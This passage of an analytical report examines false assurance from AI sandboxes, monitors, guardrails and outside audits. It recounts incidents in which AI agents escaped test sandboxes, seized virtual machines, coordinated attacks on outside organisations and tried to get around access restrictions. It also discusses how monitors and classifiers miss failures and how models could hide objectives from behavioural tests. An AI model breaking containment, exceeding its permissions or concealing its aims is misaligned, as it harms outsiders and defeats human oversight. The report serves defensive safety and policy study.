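The best example comes from the OpenAI incident. Agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it to launch further attacks. Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". If so, a commercial sandbox contained very capable agents that had full control of one customer's space. However, the agents could already reach the internet from there, so they had less need to break into the rest of Modal's platform.

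The tests run with Irregular don't support either side. There was no closed boundary for the agents to defeat, so these were not cases in which sandboxes held.

That leaves OpenAI's sandbox, which a defender could call badly configured with some justification. OpenAI gave its agents a shared password for the internal service, so they could leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw, and the service was connected to the internet. OpenAI has since removed the service from this environment. But two agents also separately gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their sandbox, so the shared service was not the only weakness. Calling every defeated sandbox badly configured would also make it impossible to show that a properly configured one had failed.

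The incidents also can't show how often sandboxes work, because successful containment rarely makes the news. Benchmarks of sandbox escape, such as the one by Marchand and colleagues, are better evidence of that, though only for particular configurations. The 2026 incidents add one clear example of agents defeating a boundary that their developer had tested.

### What part did commercial products play?

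In their accounts, the companies and AISI do not identify any purchased guardrail, monitor or kill switch as the protection that failed. OpenAI and AISI had built their own test environments, and Anthropic used one that Irregular had designed for hacking tests. These environments are unusual because the tester asks the agent to attack something and deliberately turns off protections that ordinary customers would have. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how often a business's customer-service agent would get past a commercial product.

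The internal service that OpenAI's agents exploited was Artifactory, a commercial product made by JFrog for storing software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy to control what agents could download. Wijk and colleagues understand that JFrog did not explicitly design Artifactory to isolate one user's activity from another's, so OpenAI was relying on it for more separation than its design offered. If JFrog never promised that separation, OpenAI had false assurance even though the vendor had not overclaimed.

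Irregular sold something closer to an AI control product, since its contained environment for testing dangerous models included a sandbox. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* noted that Irregular describes itself as a pioneer of "frontier" security. A client could reasonably have assumed that a security company had checked the internet connection, while Irregular may have assumed that the client knew how the machines were set up. Anthropic's description of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies is consistent with this, though neither has explained exactly how it arose.

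The developers argue that the safeguards on their released products would have helped. Anthropic says that its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym.

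These findings are encouraging, but the companies tested their own safeguards after they knew what had gone wrong. A 100-fold reduction may also be less reassuring at the scale of OpenAI's tests. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack outside systems, the reduction leaves 10 attackers instead of 1,000. In July, a single agent set up the main message board that hundreds of others used to coordinate the attack.

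## Does a trusted safety product make developers less careful?

People tend to become less careful when they trust a protection, though usually not by enough to cancel its benefit. The evidence comes from operators of automated systems, drivers and, more recently, programmers who use AI agents. Nobody appears to have tested whether frontier developers behave the same way after buying an AI control product. The 2026 incidents don't settle the question, because they can't show how much more careful the developers would have been had they trusted their sandboxes less.

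A trusted safety product could make developers less careful in several ways. Staff may stop checking a machine that seems reliable, or managers may take on riskier work because they feel protected. A company may also cancel its own tests because it has paid for someone else's.

### Less checking of a reliable machine

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the empirical studies and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the machine for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

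The review also covers automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because a decision aid failed to flag it, or do the wrong thing because the aid advised it. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. That is discouraging for a company that plans to back up its monitor with well-trained staff. But the review is much older than today's AI agents, and a company can't use it to estimate how much less its own staff would check.

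More recent figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked users to approve commands before running them. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests unread. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they read some of what it asks them to approve.

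An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, people who click through requests quickly may have been more common among those who had already seen 50 requests. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative to human approval. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that these factors are unlikely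 to explain all of it.

Experience with an agent also seems to make people check individual actions less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. These users may have learned that the agent deserves more trust, but only from the models and tasks they had used so far. They may keep checking less even after an upgrade changes how the agent behaves.

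### More risk behind a better protection

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection makes it seem safer to do so. Most of the evidence concerns cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, describe a driver who values both safety and speed. An airbag makes any given speed less dangerous. The driver can keep all the extra safety, use it all up by driving faster, or do some of each. In theory the driver could even end up less safe than before. The net effect is

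*change in risk = direct effect of the device + (extra speed × added risk per unit of speed)*

Suppose an airbag lowers a driver's yearly chance of injury by 0.20 percentage points, but the driver then goes 5 km/h faster and each extra km/h adds 0.03 points. The faster driving adds back 0.15 points, so the driver keeps a quarter of the benefit.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman applied this reasoning to the American car safety rules of the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that without the required devices, yearly road deaths would have been 20% higher. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. He argued that some buyers would have wanted the devices anyway, and that drivers offset the rest of the gain by taking more risks. His data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

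Later studies mostly found smaller offsets. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. It also found some reduction in fatal collisions with pedestrians, where Peltzman had found an increase. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers did respond to the safety devices, but the devices' direct effects appeared to "swamp" the response. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

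Studies of seat belt laws give similar results. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared belt use and deaths across all US jurisdictions. They found that belts saved lives, though significantly fewer than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers took more risks. According to FORRT's entry of the same title in a register of replications, a 2023 reassessment reached a consistent result, linking the stricter type of law to 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

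Winston and colleagues are the main exception. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The sample contained only 16 accidents that caused evident injury or worse. Roughly a fifth of the cars had airbags, so about 3.5 of those accidents would have involved a car with one if airbags made no difference. If airbags reduced injuries by 20%, as early government estimates suggested, the expected number would have been about 2.9. The sample was too small to detect that difference. Airbags also can't prevent collisions, so the number of collisions would be expected to stay the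 same if drivers had not changed their behaviour. The result for antilock brakes is harder to dismiss, since brakes should prevent collisions, but some drivers may not have used them properly. Winston and colleagues had no data on how fast anyone drove.

Peltzman later called his 1975 work "primitive", in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt*, and said that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the response in particular cases. On the evidence from cars, a partial offset is a better starting assumption than a complete one.

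The offset could be larger for a frontier developer than for a driver. A reckless driver risks injury or death, while much of the damage from a badly contained AI system would fall on outsiders, and the developer would keep the revenue from an earlier release. But a developer makes its decisions over weeks and can write down in advance how much risk it will accept, which could make the offset smaller. Car studies can't show which of these differences matters more.

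Winston and colleagues also found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get the devices. If careful companies are more likely to buy control products, buyers will have fewer accidents than non-buyers even if the products do nothing. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore make the products look better than they are and could hide any loss of care.

### When a purchased tool replaces a company's own tests

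A company with a limited safety budget could plausibly spend less on its own testing because it has bought a vendor's product, but no study seems to have measured companies' in-house testing before and after such a purchase. The closest case is the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had cut back its own testing.

An invented example shows what could happen when a purchased product replaces a company's own checks. Suppose the company's checks miss 30% of dangerous failures, the product misses 10%, and their misses are independent. The company then installs a stronger AI model, against which the product misses 50%. For simplicity, the company's own checks still miss 30%.

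| Protection | Failures missed with the old model | Failures missed with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own checks | 30% | 30% |
| The product | 10% | 50% |
| Both | 3% | 15% |

A manager could defend replacing the company's checks with the product under the old model, because this would cut the share of missed failures from 30% to 10%. With the new model, the same decision leaves the company worse off than if it had never bought the product. The company may also take a long time to find out, because it no longer runs the tests that could have shown the product had stopped working well.

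### The break-even rule

All these changes in behaviour matter only if they outweigh what the product does. Suppose a developer's AI systems carry out N risky tasks a year, and each has a chance f of causing a failure. Without the product, the developer expects N × f failures. With it, the developer becomes bolder and takes on k times as many risky tasks, while the product stops a share s of the failures. (In the notation used earlier for a vendor's claim, s is 1 − e.) The developer should now expect k × N × f × (1 − s) failures. Dividing this by the original number gives

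*risk compared with having no product = k(1 − s)*

The product lowers total risk only if this is below 1, which means that

*k < 1/(1 − s)*

The developer's exposure is the number of risky tasks. The table shows how much exposure can grow before it cancels the product's benefit, and what happens if exposure grows fivefold.

| Share of failures the product stops | Growth in exposure that cancels the benefit | Risk if exposure grows fivefold |
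|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.5 times the original |
| 80% | 5-fold | Same as the original |
| 90% | 10-fold | Half the original |
| 95% | 20-fold | A quarter of the original |
| 99% | 100-fold | One twentieth of the original |

Suppose a developer believes that a product stops 95% of failures. The developer lets its exposure grow fivefold, expecting total risk to fall to a quarter of the original level. But the 95% came from tests on an older model, and the product stops only 50% of the new model's failures. Total risk therefore rises to 2.5 times the original level, ten times what the developer expected.

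If this developer had kept its exposure constant, the product would still have halved its risk. A mistaken belief about a product that stops some failures can make the developer less safe than it was without the product only if the belief changes what the developer does.

If complacency and cancelled tests make each task c times as likely to cause a failure, the total risk becomes k × c × (1 − s) times the original, where k is the factor by which the number of risky tasks grows and s is the share of failures the product stops. If a developer doubled both its number of risky tasks and the chance that each would cause a failure, the product would have to stop 75% of failures just to keep the total risk unchanged. A failure ten times as damaging should count ten times as much, so moving to a more dangerous model can cancel the product's benefit even if the number of tasks stays the same.

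Crossing the break-even point can be reasonable. A hospital might knowingly accept somewhat more risk from an AI system that helped many more patients. False assurance occurs when the developer believes it is getting the benefits of more work at lower risk, but the risk has gone up.

### The rule applied to a real guardrail

Anthropic's auto mode is a guardrail for Claude Code. An AI model replaces most of the user's approvals and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic builds auto mode for its own agent, not as an outside vendor, but it is a rare case with figures on both how much a guardrail protects and how it changes people's work.

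In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers refused only 143. The share that got through fell from 86.4% to 11.0%. When one protection replaces another, the benefit is cancelled if exposure grows by a factor equal to the old miss rate divided by the new one. Here that factor is 86.4/11.0, so exposure could grow nearly eightfold before total risk increased.

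Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). If exposure also grew by 25%, total risk would fall to about 16% of its previous level. This is the opposite of Peltzman's result, because the extra activity the protection encourages would be far too small to cancel its benefit.

Completed changes are only a rough measure of exposure. Auto mode lets an agent work unattended for hours, so the number of unwatched actions may grow by much more than 25%. The 25% figure also comes from comparing adopters with others, and the adopters may already have been more productive.

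The conclusion also depends on how carefully people checked before. If a reviewer who caught 95% of dangerous commands switched to a classifier that missed 11%, the share that got through would rise from 5% to 11%, even if the reviewer did no more work than before. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

The classifier's miss rate is also uncertain. In earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If it were 30%, and people would have caught 13.6% of the same actions, tripling exposure would more than cancel the classifier's benefit.

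### How a belief about safeguards becomes a release decision

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. Many of these frameworks base some training or release decisions on whether safeguards are adequate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, its safeguards must meet a matching standard. If they can't, the developer should pause development or release until they do.

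Under such a rule, exposure can rise suddenly. A model that nobody outside the company could use on Monday may have a million users on Tuesday because someone has judged its safeguards adequate. Suppose the model would cause 100 serious failures a year without safeguards. A developer that believes its safeguards stop 95% of them expects five, but if they stop only 50%, there will be 50. If the developer would otherwise have kept the model back, there would have been none, so the release adds all 50, and better safeguards could only have made that increase smaller.

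This judgement becomes more important as models improve. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review that miclchen wrote with the help of an AI model, describes three arguments developers can make for a model's safety: it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, or it has no dangerous aims. Greater capability weakens the first argument, so developers have to rely more on the other two. They will therefore depend most on their estimate of s when models are new and powerful, which is also when evidence from earlier models is least likely to apply.

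Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. On risk treatment, the part that covers safeguards and monitoring, the median was 21%. The criteria most relevant to false assurance show why an outsider would find it hard to check a claim that safeguards are adequate:

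| What the framework should contain | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Measurable standards for safeguards against misuse | 10% |
| Proof that those safeguards meet the company's standard | 25% |
| Outside verification of those safeguards | 25% |
| Proof that security measures meet the company's standard | 50% |
| A policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50% |

A score of 25% means a framework partly addresses the criterion, and 50% means it does so moderately, with important gaps. None of the companies had a measurable standard, such as requiring that attempts to make the model drop its refusals succeed less than 1% of the time. Without such a figure, nobody can put a value on s or show that a decision to call the safeguards "adequate" is wrong.

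OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score for halting, but their commitments differ a lot. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its critical capability level, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge whether their safeguards are adequate partly by what their competitors do, so one company's overconfidence in its safeguards could lower the standard for others.

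The scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Some companies may test their safeguards much more thoroughly than their frameworks require, and others may not keep their promises. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding for such a young industry. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so its score may no longer apply. The study also didn't examine whether the safeguards were purchased or built in-house. Its results show that the frameworks leave room for a release based on too much confidence in a control product, but they aren't evidence that this has happened.

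### Skilled buyers and useful alarms

Frontier developers have the expertise to test a product before relying on it, and some bring in outsiders to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had Apollo Research attack auto mode for two weeks by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

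In this case, hiring an outside company led to more testing. Anthropic also warned readers not to treat 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A developer this cautious about its own results is unlikely to stop testing because of a vendor's marketing.

A monitor can also make people more attentive by showing them where to look. According to miclchen, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of records over five months. It flagged every problem that employees had reported on their own, and others that people might have missed. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. In one case, an agent had tried to get around access restrictions. OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had encouraged this, and the behavior became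 less frequent after OpenAI changed them.

Similarly, experienced users of Claude Code approve more sessions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5%. The Decoder reports Anthropic's explanation that experienced users have stopped approving every step and now intervene when something goes wrong. This may well be a better use of their attention, but it works only if they notice problems in time, and the interruption rate doesn't show how many they missed.

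A safety product can reduce risk if people are willing to leave it on. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off too. A guardrail that misses 11% of dangerous actions is a large improvement over no checks.

These are good reasons to doubt that frontier developers would respond to a control product as carelessly as Peltzman's drivers did to safety devices. But people keep reading alarms only if most of them are worth reading. Developers bypass tools that raise too many false alarms, so OpenAI lets a separate code-checking tool miss more problems in order to raise fewer of them. Staff may also become less attentive when a monitor raises no alarms, even though it may be missing failures. OpenAI says it can't confidently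 estimate how much its monitor misses in real use without dedicated tests.

A developer could test which effect is stronger among its own staff. It could randomly assign teams to see either a monitor's overall catch rate or a breakdown that includes its weak spots, then count how many of the agents' actions each team reviews.

A developer could also apply the break-even rule before taking on more risky work. If exposure is about to grow fivefold, the product must stop more than 80% of failures to lower total risk. To test this, the developer could plant 14 independent failures in the new model's work. If the product caught them all, the developer could be 95% confident that it reaches that level for failures of that kind. For a twentyfold increase, the product would need to catch all of 59 planted failures. Both tests are small enough that cost is a poor reason to skip them.

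## Does outside assurance weaken regulators' scrutiny?

Outside assurance weakens regulators' scrutiny when officials accept it in place of checks they would otherwise have made. If they could not have made those checks, they can learn something new from even a narrow audit. The main American rules that rely on outside auditors date from 2026, and nobody appears to have measured whether officials question AI companies less after reading a favourable report. The evidence so far comes from the rules, the terms of the first assessments and an older failure in the building industry.

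### What the new rules cover

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, neither law requires a company to have an audit. Under AB 1405, only auditors on a state register may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, starting in 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, who must show expertise in assessing AI risks.

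Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording.

| Rule | Is an outside assessment required? | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but the state regulates the auditors | Controls a company needs to comply with state law |
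| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, every year | Frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risks |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | The companies that signed have agreed to one | Whether their internal safety controls work |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | It would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers | Frontier developers and their models |

These rules mostly concern developers' own controls, not vendors' products, so a purchased monitor would usually come up only as part of a developer's controls. An auditor might confirm that the developer runs the monitor as its policy requires without measuring how many dangerous actions the monitor misses. An official who took the audit as approval of the monitor would have false assurance about how well it works.

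### How an audit could replace scrutiny

An audit may lower what a company expects to pay in court. Under SB 813, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit against it over harm from an AI model. Mondaq's briefing says the exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

Such a discount could make safeguards less worth buying. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, and a safeguard that costs $4 million a year would halve that. The safeguard saves $5 million, so the developer buys it. Now suppose an audit lowers the expected payments by 30%, with or without the safeguard. The safeguard would then cut them from $7 million to $3.5 million, saving less than it costs, although it would prevent as much harm as before.

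An auditor who insisted on the safeguard would solve this problem. The words "not conclusive" also let a court ask what the auditor tested. AB 1405 requires reports to describe the audit's limitations and the remedies for any faults, so the audit could be used against a company that ignored those remedies.

Officials also depend on auditors because few government agencies could test a frontier model themselves. California's Government Operations Agency will register auditors and can investigate them, but the two laws don't make it test the AI systems they audit. Several things must then go right before an official acts on a fault:

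*chance that an official acts = a × b × c × d*

Here a is the chance that the audit's scope includes the fault, b that the auditor finds it, c that the report describes it clearly, and d that the official responds. If these are 60%, 70%, 90% and 80%, the official acts on about 30% of faults. An agency whose own inspections caught only 20% would gain by switching to audits, and would gain more by using both. But if a more capable model cut the auditor's chance of finding a fault from 70% to 20%, the official would act on only about 9% of faults, and an agency that had stopped its own inspections would be worse off, like a company that cancels its own tests.

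Regulators who rely on old reports could also miss such a change. SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplicate work by letting companies reuse reports they commissioned for similar standards, after an analysis of the gaps. This saves money, but the analysis would have to cover changes in the AI system as well as differences between the standards. Illinois' yearly audits could similarly miss changes made between audits. Developers there must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, which helps, but they write that report themselves.

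A certificate gives an official a defensible reason to stop examining a company. If something later goes wrong, the official can point to the auditor, whereas without a certificate they might have to justify the decision themselves. The temptation to rely on a certificate is strongest when the rules require an assessment but don't specify how good it must be.

The White House accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai also warns that if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. Officials could make the same mistake. Desai runs Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, so stricter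 standards for assessors might well bring her company business, but the gap she describes is real.

The FRONTIER Act could give outside evaluators a firmer legal footing. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte sponsor the bill and that OpenAI supports it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A CDT paper she co-wrote warns of capture, in which assessors come to serve the companies they assess.

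### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The first large trial of such assessments began without a law requiring it. On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said this work also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

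| Assessor | Main task | Announced length | Related product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Watcher, a monitor for AI agents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing models' internal workings | None given | The analysis platform it will use at OpenAI |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | None given | None identified |
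| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Docent, a tool for analysing agents' behaviour |

The assessors will see much more than an ordinary customer. Depending on the task, OpenAI gives them access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring records and staff. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will investigate training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits on its work.

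The agreements still fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves assessment team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. It also notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm many of these limits.

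In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read the internal messages in which employees discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

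OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but the pilot is still not what Altman described.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a regulator, this is the most important omission, because the state laws are largely about such compliance. An official could read four favourable reports on OpenAI and still not know whether the company had kept its commitments.

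The public reports will also leave out some of the riskiest models. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was experimental, so a report on released models might have missed it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its agreement doesn't provide for sending them to a regulator.

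The terms have improved in some ways. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication (METR, 2026). Under Apollo's new terms, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how any removals affect its conclusions. In September, OpenAI proposed principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for security flaws, as long as the published report still records that they existed.

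By early December, Apollo, one of the assessors, was complaining publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is accurate, a finding that the model did nothing wrong would be weak evidence about the rest of its training, let alone about other models.

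### Assessors with products to sell

Goodfire has the clearest conflict of interest. It will use its own platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. thezvi says the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal suggests some independence, and the work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should count it as help for the developer rather than as an outside check.

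Apollo's incentives are less clear. One claim it will assess is that a model's reasoning about subverting its developer would be detectable. Finding that OpenAI's monitoring was weak could help Apollo sell its own monitor, while a gentle report could help it win more work from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either motive has influenced Apollo, and its complaints about access are some evidence that the second has not.

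Transluce and METR are both nonprofits. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing power. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure to please OpenAI, but some pressure remains because only OpenAI can give an assessor access to its next model. Transluce already hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment.

OpenAI's announcement includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen assessors for conflicts. A developer has reason to fear that an assessor will take secrets to a rival, but a regulator should worry more about a different conflict, that the assessor hopes to sell the developer something.

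AB 1405 is stricter on this point. An auditor may not carry out a covered audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the audit's subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Under rules like these, Goodfire could hardly audit a training run it had helped to debug. But the rules apply to audits of compliance with state law, which OpenAI's pilots don't seem to be.

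Assessors can lose their independence even when they have nothing to sell. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, a professor of law and technology, who called placing auditors alongside a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors who share desks and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them. But he says auditors need access to people more than to documents. Regulators therefore can't solve the problem simply by keeping auditors out of a company's offices.

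Working inside a company may also slightly affect an assessor's test results. Krywko describes experiments in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI developer. An embedded assessor who appears to be an employee may therefore get more cautious answers than the public does.

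### The audit gap

Even an honest assessor with good access may be unable to establish what a law seems to require. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI rules increasingly depend on claims such as "this model has no hidden objectives". Assessors mostly test such claims by observing what a model does, but a model that hides an objective during the test can produce the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

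Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden objective before the test, and h the chance that a model with one would pass. Assume that a model without one always passes. After a pass, the probability of a hidden objective is

*ph / (ph + 1 − p)*

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one would always pass the test. If a model with a hidden objective would also always pass, the probability after a pass is still 10%. If it would pass half the time, the probability falls to 5.3%, and if it would pass one time in ten, to 1.1%. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is therefore strongest when models conceal their aims very well. A test can still be informative about a model that sometimes slips, but to know how informative,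 the official needs to estimate h, the chance that a model with a hidden objective would pass.

For each rule, they estimate two levels of access to the AI system: A, the level that the rule's accepted evidence assumes, and V, the level that independent assessors can normally get. The scale has five levels, from observing a model's behaviour to inspection by state inspectors with special legal powers. When V is below A, they say there is an audit gap. They code a rule green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if assessors could not close it with the tools they now widely use.

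Seth and Sankarapu applied this scheme to 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. Most were rated amber, and none was green for every claim it covered. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, did best, with a mix of green and amber, because it mostly covers properties that behavioural tests can measure, such as bias and robustness.

The count is much weaker evidence than the argument behind it. Seth and Sankarapu devised the scale and assigned the ratings themselves, and they acknowledge that V partly reflects a judgement about what assessors ought to be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. Their discussion also mentions four red entries, but their table has three, apparently because the discussion counts California's vetoed SB 1047 twice.

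The ratings don't follow consistently from the definitions either. California's SB 53, South Korea's AI law and India's guidelines have the same access level in the table, but SB 53 is rated red and the other two amber. Several instruments that assume only behavioural evidence are also amber, although assessors can already get that level of access. The colours seem to depend partly on how ambitious Seth and Sankarapu thought each instrument's safety claims were, which is reasonable to assess but differs from the gap they defined. Other researchers could easily reach a different count.

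Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside assessors rarely have the access needed to run such a classifier. Seth and Sankarapu concede that internal evidence could become another source of unjustified confidence, because a result can be repeatable without measuring what matters for safety.

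Their more modest proposal, which would be easier to adopt now, is for lawmakers to state what behavioural tests can and can't establish, and to require different evidence for different claims. An official could then accept a test result as proof that a model can do something dangerous, without accepting a clean result as proof that it has no hidden aims.

A control product could partly avoid the problem, because a good sandbox limits the harm a model can do whatever its aims. Seth and Sankarapu accept this, provided the control holds. To judge whether it will, the official would need to know the sandbox's validated range, including which models it was tested against.

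### Certificates and the Grenfell Tower fire

In the building industry, people have relied on certificates beyond what the tests supported, with disastrous results. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread mainly through plastic-cored cladding panels, which contractors had fitted over combustible insulation. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, described how manufacturers had sold combustible insulation for tall buildings.

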